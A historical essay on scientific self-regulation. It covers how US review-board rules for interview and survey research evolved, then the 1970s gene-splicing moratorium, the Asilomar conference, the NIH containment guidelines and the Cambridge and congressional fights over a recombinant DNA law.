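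After Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election on a promise of less regulation, McCarthy presented the new rules as deregulation that would free about 80 percent of research, a figure Schrag thinks he made up. The outgoing secretary signed them on 13 January 1981. They bound only research that the department itself conducted or funded. A survey or interview study needed review only if it met all three of these conditions:

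1. The researcher recorded the answers in a way that could identify the people who gave them.
2. The answers, if they got out, could expose those people to legal liability or damage their finances or employability.
3. The study dealt with sensitive aspects of their own behaviour, such as crime, drug use, drinking or sex.

Interviews with public officials and candidates for office were always exempt. The American Sociological Association told its members to "take heart". Pool was grateful but uneasy, because he expected universities to keep applying the same procedures to all research, regardless of who funded it.

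### The exemptions shrink, 1981 to 1995

He was proved right within months. By March 1981 McCarthy's office was preparing model agreements that encouraged universities to apply the federal standards to research without federal money, and by 1985 Pattullo estimated that most had signed. A committee of federal employees, chaired by McCarthy, then worked on a single text for all agencies without holding open meetings. This became the Common Rule in 1991, so called because fifteen other departments and agencies adopted it along with the health department.

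The new text dropped the third condition and added damage to "reputation" to the second. A sociologist might, for example, interview named factory workers about their managers and get answers that could get the workers fired but revealed nothing about crime, drugs, drink or sex. Such a study was exempt under the 1981 rules but lost its exemption in 1991. Pool had died in 1984, and no one of his stature was following the rule changes. In 1995 the department also advised that researchers should not decide for themselves that their work was exempt, so even an exempt study now usually needed someone else to confirm its status.

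### The revised Common Rule

Complaints about the burden of review increased again. In 2006, a committee of the American Association of University Professors asked for a straightforward exemption from review for surveys, interviews and observation in public places. In 2011, the health department announced a revision of the rules, promising in the title to reduce "Burden, Delay, and Ambiguity for Investigators", and Schrag (2011) submitted a comment welcoming it.

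The final rule, published in January 2017, removed oral history, journalism, biography, literary criticism, legal research and historical scholarship from the definition of research, as long as the work focuses on the particular people it describes. Surveys and interviews still counted as research but received wider exemptions, some of which require a limited review by the board. Most minimal-risk studies no longer needed yearly re-approval, and a single board would normally review a study conducted at several American sites.

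Historians had got roughly what Pool wanted, but sociologists had not. Social Science Space's *Common Rule Reform* (2017) called the result "A Botched Job", and Schrag told IRB Advisor, for *The Big Chill* (2017), that the changes fell short. Higher education associations were among those who asked for a later start, as Kwon reported in *New Federal Policy for Human Research Subjects Delayed*. The agencies moved the start date from January to July 2018, and then required general compliance from 21 January 2019.

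That version was still in force in April 2026, when the Congressional Research Service updated its account. A 2022 proposal to bring the Food and Drug Administration's separate rules into line with it was still unfinished. The Service listed open questions for Congress that had little to do with interviews, including whether the rule protects people whose identifiable records are used to develop AI, and whether AI makes it easier to identify people in anonymous data.

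### What boards achieve and cost

The best early evidence comes from a University of Michigan survey for the national commission. Its researchers drew a probability sample of 61 institutions from more than 420 with approved boards, and studied projects reviewed between July 1974 and June 1975. They interviewed more than 2,000 investigators, over 800 board members and others who knew the boards well, and almost 1,000 subjects or people who had consented on their behalf.

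The average board had 14 members and spent 760 member-hours a year on 43 proposals. Boards asked for more information or changes in about half of all proposals, and changed the consent arrangements in a quarter. But on average the revised consent forms were no more readable or complete than the originals, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. Between 96 and 99 percent of researchers and board members agreed that review had protected subjects at least to some extent. Almost half the behavioural and social researchers also thought boards made judgments they weren't qualified to make.

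Investigators reported harm to subjects in 3 percent of projects, most of it trivial or temporary. Five people died, all in cancer studies. Investigators reported harmful effects in four of the 729 behavioural projects. These figures suggest that social research was fairly safe, but they cannot show that boards made it so. The investigators were reporting on themselves, and every project in the sample had already passed review. DuVal's *The Human Subjects Protection Committee* (1979) noted that the sample also excluded projects that boards had rejected outright.

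Later researchers studied the boards' judgment more closely. In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz reported sending the same three protocols, each with serious ethical problems and a flawed design, to 32 boards. The 22 that took part reached varying verdicts, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Charles Lidz and colleagues later observed 104 reviews by 20 panels at large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases but did not compare risks with benefits in half the reviews. Both studies concern medical centres, so they are better evidence of how well boards do their original job than of how well they review interviews.

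Abbott and Grady's *A systematic review of the empirical literature evaluating IRBs* (2011) gathered 43 studies of American boards. Many found that boards differed in how they interpreted the regulations, how long they took and what they decided, but none evaluated whether boards were effective. In 2023, the title of a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, still called for action to "Examine Effectiveness". The newest comparable work, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership and Expertise* by Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025), covers who sits on boards and what they know, but not whether boards reduce harm to subjects.

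Nobody has measured how much harm review boards prevent. That would require comparing similar studies with and without review, which universities cannot easily arrange. The available evidence is weak, but for surveys it favours the critics of review. In 1979 officials found that most of the government's own surveys went ahead without review, with no evidence of bad consequences, and no wave of unethical interviewing seems to have followed the looser rules of 1981. There is no similar evidence for medical experiments, and their history before 1966 suggests that review prevents harm.

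There is also little evidence on how much review boards burden research. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that burdens were likely when a study ran at several centres, each with its own board, but that nobody was systematically collecting evidence nationally. The 2017 rule addressed these multi-centre studies.

### Censorship, lost research and protected subjects

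The critics had a better case than the health officials about hazards. On the available record, ordinary interviews rarely hurt anyone. Pattullo's formula also kept review for deception, which some of the most criticised social research had used. The sociologist Laud Humphreys, for example, had deceived men who sought sex in public toilets.

Social scientists failed to keep review out of their fields, but in 1981 they won most of what they asked for, which is unusual for people seeking an exemption from an existing rule.

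Pool's charge of censorship is the hardest to judge because it depends on what censorship means. The charge was true if having to ask permission counts, but boards rarely forbade research. In the 1970s survey, 1 percent of behavioural researchers said that a board had ever rejected one of their proposals, compared with 6 percent of biomedical researchers. When Robert Cleary surveyed political science departments in 1987, those that answered reported 159 protocols cleared unchanged, 22 cleared after changes and none refused. Only 54 of 115 department heads replied, though, and the rules were at their loosest in those years. Counting refusals also leaves out any student who picks a safer topic to avoid the wait. Of 20 universities that gave an estimate on their websites around 2003, 15 told researchers to allow at least four weeks.

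The rule has lasted more than fifty years, though the interview exemption kept its 1981 form for ten years. Pool's most accurate forecast was that universities would apply the procedures well beyond what the government required. National Academies staff checked 47 university websites for the same 2003 study and found that three-quarters of the boards required review of undergraduates' research.

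## Biologists halt gene splicing and write their own rules, 1971 to 1976

The biologists who learned to join genes from different organisms in the early 1970s warned about the dangers of their own experiments and drafted safety rules before any legislature had proposed to regulate the work. Social scientists, by contrast, spent decades trying to escape rules that officials had written with medicine in mind.

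### The experiment Berg gave up

Paul Berg wanted to find out how genes work in animal cells. Biologists already used phages, viruses that infect bacteria, to carry genes from one bacterium to another. Berg hoped that SV40, a monkey virus, could carry genes into animal cells. Researchers had found in the early 1960s that SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine.

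In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a new graduate student in his laboratory, began preparing to put SV40's genes into bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reconstructs her plan, which went roughly as follows:

1. Mertz would start with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. Hers carried genes for digesting the sugar galactose, which would show her which bacteria had taken it up.
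2. She would use a hybrid ring that joined the plasmid to the virus's own ring of DNA. David Jackson, a colleague, was working out how to make it.
3. She would put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and that geneticists commonly used in the laboratory.
4. As the bacteria multiplied, they would copy the virus's genes along with their own. She could then return mutant pieces of the virus to animal cells and see what its genes did, including any part they played in causing tumours.

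In June 1971 Mertz described the plan to her class on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and a gut bacterium carrying its genes might multiply inside a laboratory worker and spread to other people. Fredrickson, who ran NIH during the later dispute, writes in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Pollack suggested using "a phage that doesn't grow in a bug that grows in your gut".

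To harm anyone, the bacteria had to escape the laboratory dish and either survive in the gut or pass the plasmid to bacteria that could. The virus's genes then had to reach human cells in working order and cause cancer there. Nobody could give a probability for any of these steps.

Berg at first dismissed the worry, according to Cobb (2025) in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. He then consulted other scientists, including Joshua Lederberg, and by the end of 1971 he had postponed the experiment. Mertz had already told him she wouldn't do it. In June 1972 she made the hybrid rings by a much easier method, using EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA, leaving ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried them in *E. coli*, she said she had destroyed them in a steriliser. In Yi's account,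 she gave up a real chance of being the first to clone a gene.

In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the dangers of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any of the known viruses caused cancer in people. Francis Black of Yale argued that if five or ten people died in the search for a cure, "this might be a small price" for the lives it would save. James Watson replied that he couldn't accept the deaths so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the research. Afterwards Berg had his laboratory staff tested. All of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant the virus had infected them, though none reported falling ill.

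### The letters of 1973 and 1974

Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, unintentionally spread the alarm. In June 1973 he told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire, about an experiment he had done with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They had used EcoRI to join two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics, and the combined plasmid had worked in *E. coli*. Somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

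Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the remaining participants discussed them for about half an hour. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and to publish the request. In their letter, published in *Science* in September, Singer and Söll warned of new plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" that might endanger laboratory workers and the public. One Academy official who supported the request said he was as worried about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the molecules.

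At Singer's suggestion the Academy gave the job to Berg, who met six colleagues at MIT on 17 April 1974. He had learned that other scientists were asking for plasmids in order to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up. "I was really shocked," he told Time's *Doomsday*. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist at the meeting, said that if the group had any guts it would tell people not to do these experiments. The letter that came out of the meeting appeared in July, and Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

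- Type 1 was making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. It also covered plasmids that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature.
- Type 2 was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a bacterial plasmid or another virus.

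Mertz's plan was a type 2 experiment. Biologists could still put ordinary animal genes into bacteria, but the group asked them to weigh such work carefully, because animal DNA often contains stretches resembling those of tumour viruses. The pause was to last until somebody had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent a sixteen-page reply to hundreds of colleagues, promising to stop his type 1 experiments and arguing for tighter limits. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a public health laboratory in London, was furious. *Nature* had dropped a word from the Berg group's letter, which made it seem to ban his long-standing research. He also complained of the letter's pompous tone. Some Europeans suspected a trick. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, reported one colleague's fear that the Americans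 were creating "a closed shop", where they would keep exploring the method while discouraging everyone else. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) found in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that European scientists feared falling further behind the United States.

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for an AI safety institute, also found that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. There were no inspectors, so this means only that no breach came to light. The moratorium was also easier to keep than it sounds, since it covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months.

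It did not cover commerce. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method of gene splicing, developed by Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the July letter. According to Yi, Berg knew about the patent effort and had reservations. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control the safe use of the technique. The European suspicions about the banned experiments were wrong, but Americans were establishing a claim to the field while part of its research was paused.

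### The conference at Asilomar

The meeting the letter had called for ran from 24 to 27 February 1975, again at Asilomar. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from abroad, and 21 from the news media. They invited people who were doing or planning gene-splicing research, experts on its hazards, and speakers chosen by the session chairmen. Berg drew up the final list. The reporters agreed to file nothing until the conference ended.

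Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. None of the group's members attended, and one, Jonathan King, said that having "one left guy" among 150 people would have been a set-up. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist on the organising committee, believed that most participants read the letter and threw it away.

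The organisers also limited the subject. Opening the conference, David Baltimore of MIT said that gene splicing was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with this. The working group on plasmids had written that military use was perhaps the greatest danger of all, and wanted the conference to call for a treaty against it. The organisers left this out of their statement. In the last session Baltimore explained that participants were split, and that some saw any absolute ban as a matter of "rights of free inquiry", the freedom framing. Berg's compromise was for the conference to say that some experiments should not go ahead with any containment then available, which left open whether they could later.

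Cobb thinks the conference would have been better with Matthew Meselson there, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons and knew both sides of the subject. A treaty banning such weapons came into force a month later, but the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop them by gene splicing. It is unclear how much difference the technique made. Grace reports that decades later Baltimore still thought natural organisms were more promising as weapons than engineered ones.

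Human genetic engineering was off the agenda too, although scientists had discussed it publicly since the late 1950s. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, argues that Asilomar narrowed a broad argument about the future of humanity to one about laboratory safety. The programme included a session on "ethical and legal concerns", but lawyers ran it.

Much of the open conflict came on the second day, when the plasmid group presented a long and cautious scheme for classifying experiments. Lederberg feared its recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation", much as he had warned senators in 1968 against fixing rules too early. Anderson asked which members of the group had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Watson then called for an end to the moratorium without the group's proposed categories of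 restriction. Singer immediately stood and asked what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter. Brenner asked whether anyone present believed the work carried no risk at all.

Brenner also offered a solution in a session he led that afternoon on biological containment, which means using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A group of phage specialists stayed up late and by morning had designed a safer phage for carrying genes.

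On the third evening, Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that the public, acting through government, would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, explained how they might have to pay for accidents. A court could find a researcher negligent for taking too little care or, under strict liability, make the responsible party pay for harm from a dangerous activity even if everyone had been careful. An infected technician might also claim workers' compensation, and Dworkin suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this alarmed the scientists and made them more determined to finish the job themselves.

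The organisers spent that night writing a statement. The participants had only until noon the next day to discuss it, and Berg tried to avoid formal votes. Brenner forced one by proposing that work should resume with appropriate safeguards, and nearly everyone voted in favour. The participants then argued over details until the lunch bell, when Berg asked for a vote on the whole text. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a text he hadn't seen. One observer counted about four hands against, although five people are on record as voting no: Cohen, Watson, Lederberg, the Wisconsin geneticist Waclaw Szybalski and the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky.

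### Rules for a risk nobody could measure

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each level with precautions. The organisers expected to start with strict precautions and relax them as knowledge improved. An NIH advisory committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent more than a year writing permanent rules, which Fredrickson, the director of NIH, issued on 23 June 1976.

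Singer (1977) explains the system in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. NIH temporarily banned some experiments, including those that used DNA from the most dangerous microbes, copied the genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum, or released altered organisms into the environment. Every permitted experiment needed two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organisms. Work with *E. coli* had to use K-12, a laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human gut.

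| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | P1 plus special equipment and procedures to limit accidental escape |
| P3 | Stricter versions of these, including safety cabinets and air pressure kept below that of the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility built for maximum containment |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12 bacteria, with plasmids or phages unlikely to spread to other bacteria |
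| EK2 | Weakened bacteria, plasmids or phages, with laboratory tests showing that no more than about one in 100 million of the added genes would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including people or other primates |

K-12's weakness was that it could survive passage through the gut and might transfer its plasmid to the bacteria living there. NIH therefore required plasmids that could not transfer themselves, and advised people taking antibiotics not to do the work, since the drugs might let K-12 colonize the gut. The best-known EK2 strain was χ1776, which Curtiss built and named for the bicentenary of American independence.

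Mertz's abandoned experiment shows what the rules meant in practice. Suppose she had wanted to revive it in January 1977:

1. She would first check the list of banned experiments. NIH barred DNA from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute ranked as moderate risk, such as feline leukaemia virus. The Institute ranked SV40 as low risk, so she could go ahead.
2. She would then look up the source of the foreign DNA. For DNA from an animal virus, the guidelines required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.
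3. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so she would need a P4 laboratory, and very few existed anywhere.
4. Her own plasmid was not approved for EK2 either. She would have to move the virus's genes to one of the two plasmids that NIH had certified for use in χ1776, or to the one approved phage.
5. If tests then showed that a particular piece of the virus was free of harmful genes, she could move that piece to a P3 laboratory with an EK2 host.

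Under the Asilomar statement she could have used a moderate-risk laboratory, roughly equivalent to P3, with a weakened host. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* confirms that the conference's recommendations were generally less strict than its own rules. The experiment that had started five years of argument was now legal but nearly impossible to do.

The NIH guidelines bound only the agency's own laboratories and the researchers it funded. NIH (1976) said it expected other laboratories, in the United States and abroad, to adopt them. Companies using their own money could ignore them, and so could scientists with grants from other federal agencies, unless the agency or the scientist's institution imposed them. The European Molecular Biology Organization, a private association of leading scientists, had discussed proposed NIH rules in February 1976 and wanted Western Europe to adopt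 them so that researchers on both sides of the Atlantic would work under the same limits.

In September 1976, NIH published *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*, an assessment of the environmental effects of its rules. In it, officials admitted that confidence in the rules "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists". They had issued the rules before finishing the assessment, arguing that a delay would make an escape more likely.

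### Foresight or self-protection

Luis Campos, a historian who led the planning of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025, described three competing accounts of the original conference in a speech reported by Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Some people see it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elitist gathering that shut the public out. Whether the disruption was needless depends on how hazardous gene splicing was, which biologists had not yet tested in 1975.

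The order of events supports the admirers' view, at least until 1974. No one outside the field had proposed a limit when Berg put off his experiment or when the eleven signed their letter. The signers were competing for priority in a very fast-moving field, and some were giving up experiments they wanted to do, so it is hard to see their restraint as a manoeuvre against regulators.

The critics have a stronger case about the conference. Baltimore told participants at the start that if they could not agree, there was no one else to turn to, and the lawyers' warnings made agreement more urgent. Even Fredrickson, who had good reason to defend the process, saw the profession's belief in its right to regulate itself as the central theme of the controversy. The profession also kept control of the next stage. Of the 14 members of the NIH committee in July 1976, eight had been at Asilomar, including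 Szybalski, who had voted against the statement. Only one, a professor of public affairs, came from outside science and medicine. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a time but eventually bred distrust.

The scientists probably wanted more than autonomy, however, because the committee made the rules stricter than the conference had asked, even though they would slow down many members' own work. The scientists still decided which dangers counted, and they chose the one they felt best able to judge, the escape of an organism from a laboratory.

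Even on that subject they lacked some of the expertise they needed. Zinder recalled in an interview that most early gene splicers had "very little microbiological training" and did not know the usual ways of avoiding infection (quoted in Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Anderson and another British bacteriologist had brought evidence to Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb it. A drafting group with more experience of epidemics might well have asked for looser rules.

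## Biologists against a gene-splicing law, 1976 to 1982

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines for gene splicing, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on whether to allow the work in the city. Within a year Congress had also taken up the subject, although biologists had already written their own rules. Cook-Deegan recalls in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that in March 1977 most people in Washington thought a federal law was inevitable and argued only about its contents. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over the next few years, but none became law.

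### The Cambridge hearings

The Cambridge dispute began over a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build at P3, the second-strictest of the four containment levels. In February 1976 the university announced the required public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper. Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of gene-splicing rules around Boston, that the notice mentioned "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA. Few people came, but several Harvard biologists thought the site unsafe, and scientists who shared their worries invited a city councillor to watch a university committee discuss it. A Boston weekly then ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary passed to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

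Vellucci had been picking fights with Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. He warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", as Time reported, which made him an easy target for anyone who thought the opposition hysterical. His questions at the hearings were better, and raised an issue the scientists at Asilomar had not considered when they ranked experiments by risk, which was who lived near the laboratories. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived. The dean conceded that he would sympathize with the mayor's position.

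That summer the council obtained a three-month halt, which it later extended by four months. Chira wrote in *Red Tape and DNA*, a report for Harvard's student newspaper, that the halt covered all recombinant DNA research in the city, but *Time* described an agreement by Harvard and MIT to stop only P3 work. The council also set up a citizens' board, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to judge the danger to residents.

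The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, an engineer, a businessman and a homemaker, and none of them did this kind of research. They met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977). Park and Thacher belonged to Science for the People, the left-wing group that had written to the Asilomar conference. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions such as health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the universities' own committees. The board explained that its members had no stake in the work and so had never worried about whether Harvard might lose grants or professors. The council made the board's recommendations law in February.

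Maxine Singer, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, praised the board the next month. In a talk reprinted in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), she said that its report must surely quiet doubts about whether lay people could handle complex technical questions. Many of the scientists bound by the ordinance felt differently. David Baltimore complained to the MIT provost that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's biologists, whose P3 laboratory was still unfinished, had to borrow bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor or further away.

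Chira reports that workers in one Harvard laboratory also believed they could have made a discovery that University of California researchers announced in the spring of 1977, had the city not stopped them. This was probably the cloning of the rat insulin gene in San Francisco, the first time anyone had cloned a mammal's gene. If so, the two laboratories are hard to compare, because the San Francisco team had a head start that no laboratory following the rules could have had. Cook-Deegan's account shows that the team first did the experiment with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed those bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

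### Senator Kennedy's bill and the House bill

The dispute in Cambridge changed what many scientists wanted from Congress. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, Park and Thacher noticed that academic scientists and drug companies who had fiercely opposed legal controls now favoured a national law. The scientists and companies hoped it would override city and state rules and spare them another dispute like the one in Cambridge, much as AI companies would later ask Congress to override state AI laws. Drug companies were also used to federal inspections and expected to manage a few more.

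The bill they got came from Edward Kennedy, the Massachusetts senator who had chaired the hearings on the Tuskegee study. He had objected to the way biologists settled matters at Asilomar. *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a law journal article, quotes his complaint that they were making public policy and "making it in private". In April 1977 he introduced the Carter administration's proposal, which gave the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare the power to regulate. By July his committee had made it much stronger. In the House, Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the health subcommittee, kept closer to the original.

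| | Kennedy's Senate bill, July 1977 | Rogers's House bill, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would set the rules | A new national commission of 11 members, six of them from outside biology | The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare |
| Who would enforce them | Some 50 federal inspectors, who could examine laboratories and confiscate or destroy organisms | Mainly a biohazards committee at each institution, with a third of its members from outside |
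| Whom they would bind | Everyone, including companies | Everyone, including companies |
| Stricter state and city rules | Allowed | Allowed only if needed to protect health or the environment |

Kennedy's bill would have required laboratories to hold a licence and allowed the commission to revoke it and impose heavy daily fines. His committee estimated that the commission, its staff and its inspectors would cost about $3.6 million in the first year. The safety standards were hardly in dispute. Burke Zimmerman, a biologist on Rogers's staff, wrote in a paper explaining a later bill that nobody in Congress had ever proposed anything other than the NIH guidelines. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman blamed most of the outside opposition on scientists who did not understand administrative law and took federal involvement to mean repression.

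He had a point, but the scientists objected mainly to losing control. When the rules were a condition of funding, a committee made up largely of their colleagues wrote them, and an agency that wanted the research to succeed enforced them. Kennedy's bill would have given both jobs to people with no such interest in the research. His committee's report cited NIH's funding of the research as a reason not to give the power to its parent department.

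### Halvorson's coalition and the Friends of DNA

Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University who had just finished a term as president of the American Society for Microbiology, led the scientists' resistance. He brought together the leaders of more than two dozen scientific societies, including the Genetics Society of America and the Association of American Medical Colleges, with some 500,000 members between them. The group agreed on a set of principles:

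- The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare should regulate the research, and its secretary should be free to change the standards as knowledge improved.
- Committees at each institution should do most of the work of keeping it safe.
- Researchers should have substantial representation on those committees.

These principles allowed for some kind of law, and the House bill met most of them. Halvorson argued that the Senate bill would create an expensive bureaucracy and give lay people too much authority. He also claimed that four years of experiments had turned up no bacteria made more harmful by foreign DNA. His coalition was unusually large. Scientific societies had seldom lobbied together, and many had no office in Washington. He said that members were outraged when the bill was explained to them.

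Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned in the spring of 1977 that if regulation went far enough, "science could be shattered". In June, 137 participants at that year's Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids signed a letter to Congress against the Kennedy bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, which shared their view. Participants at the 1973 conference had voted for the letter that first made the hazards public. Roy Curtiss, who had wanted a tighter moratorium in 1974, had meanwhile written to the director of NIH with evidence for loosening the guidelines.

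The universities lobbied separately, and cared most about pre-emption. Harvard and two other universities formed a loose group called the Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a representative, Nan Nixon, who later registered as a lobbyist. Harvard argued that overlapping federal and state rules would waste researchers' time, and that scientists should not have to choose a university based on local ordinances. When an amendment weakened the pre-emption clause in Rogers's bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Harley Staggers, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the full committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff found mistakes in the draft, and Rogers wrote another version that restored a strong clause. One aide called the result "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", Chira reported in *Playing to Win*.

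Kennedy and environmental groups thought cities should be free to set stricter rules. The White House wavered, and its official handling the issue said Cambridge seemed to have found a compromise it could live with, which the administration would hate to override. The disagreement helped to stall the legislation, since the universities wanted a law only if it pre-empted local rules, and Kennedy would accept little pre-emption.

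Some biologists wanted Congress to act, for different reasons. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Jonathan King of MIT feared that industry would exploit the technique while ignoring the guidelines. Wald defended the Cambridge halt because it had brought the subject to the public's attention, and said that colleagues who privately agreed with him had kept quiet while their university lobbied. Singer did not oppose the research, but she told the House of an "urgent need" to make the guidelines enforceable on work without federal money. She thought that NIH, as the main sponsor, was the wrong agency to do this, a view closer to Kennedy's than to Halvorson's.

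### How the bills died

In September 1977 Stanley Cohen sent the director of NIH an unpublished result suggesting that bacteria could join DNA from different species without human help. Later that month Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, citing the new evidence. He now wanted to extend the guidelines to everyone for a short time.

The San Francisco case might have saved the legislation. *Science* revealed the use of the uncertified plasmid at the end of September, and Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois held hearings on it in November. He warned the scientists that if Congress now passed a law, they would have brought it on their colleagues. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, concluded afterward that the guidelines could not survive on trust between scientists alone. He agreed with Halvorson that a mild national law was worth having.

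The bill that followed, described in Zimmerman's paper, would have lasted two years and applied the safety sections of the NIH guidelines to everybody. The secretary could enforce it by suspending grants, imposing a $5,000 fine or going to court. A commission would study the long-term uses of genetic engineering but would have no power to regulate. Fredrickson called the bill "the most promising solution yet proposed". According to Chira's *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, Staggers's committee approved it in March 1978 with a pre-emption clause. Neither the full House nor the Senate passed it before that Congress ended in the autumn.

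Lobbying was only part of the reason the 1977 bills stalled. Zimmerman thought they contained so much administrative detail that amendments piled up and progress stopped, perhaps "through sheer inertia". By May 1978 Kennedy and Stevenson were asking the secretary to extend the guidelines under an old public health law on communicable disease, which would have made new legislation unnecessary. The department's lawyers doubted that the old law allowed this. The scientists' campaign delayed legislation, and in the meantime the evidence, or at least the general reading of it, moved in their favour.

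### The evidence that gene splicing was safe

Three pieces of evidence mattered most. In November 1977, Shing Chang and Cohen published the result that had impressed Kennedy. Their bacteria contained the gene for EcoRI, the enzyme gene splicers used to cut DNA. When the cells took up pieces of foreign DNA, including animal DNA, the enzyme and the cells' own repair machinery joined the pieces to a plasmid. Cohen concluded that gene splicers were only repeating something that happened in nature, so their molecules were not truly new.

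This argument was weaker than it seemed in Congress. The researchers had treated the cells with chemicals to make them absorb DNA, and had supplied both the enzyme and the fragments. The experiment showed that such joining was possible inside a living cell, but not how often it happens in a sewer or a gut. Natural organisms can also be dangerous, as the cholera bacterium is. The result did answer critics who thought that the genes of different species always stay separate in nature.

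The second piece of evidence came from a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where about fifty scientists considered K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Many of them specialized in gut bacteria and infection and knew more about disease than most gene splicers did. Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University, who chaired the meeting, reported to Fredrickson in July that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA into K-12 could not turn it into a bacterium that would cause an epidemic. To cause one, a strain has to survive stomach acid, settle in the gut, damage its host and spread to other people, and K-12 lacks most of the many genes this requires.

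Some participants, including King, objected that the letter hid a disagreement. They thought the meeting had heard evidence that K-12 might pass its plasmids to hardier bacteria in the gut, and that this remained a serious concern. An organism can injure a laboratory worker without starting an epidemic. The unanimous statement was sound about K-12 and epidemics, but politicians took it to cover more.

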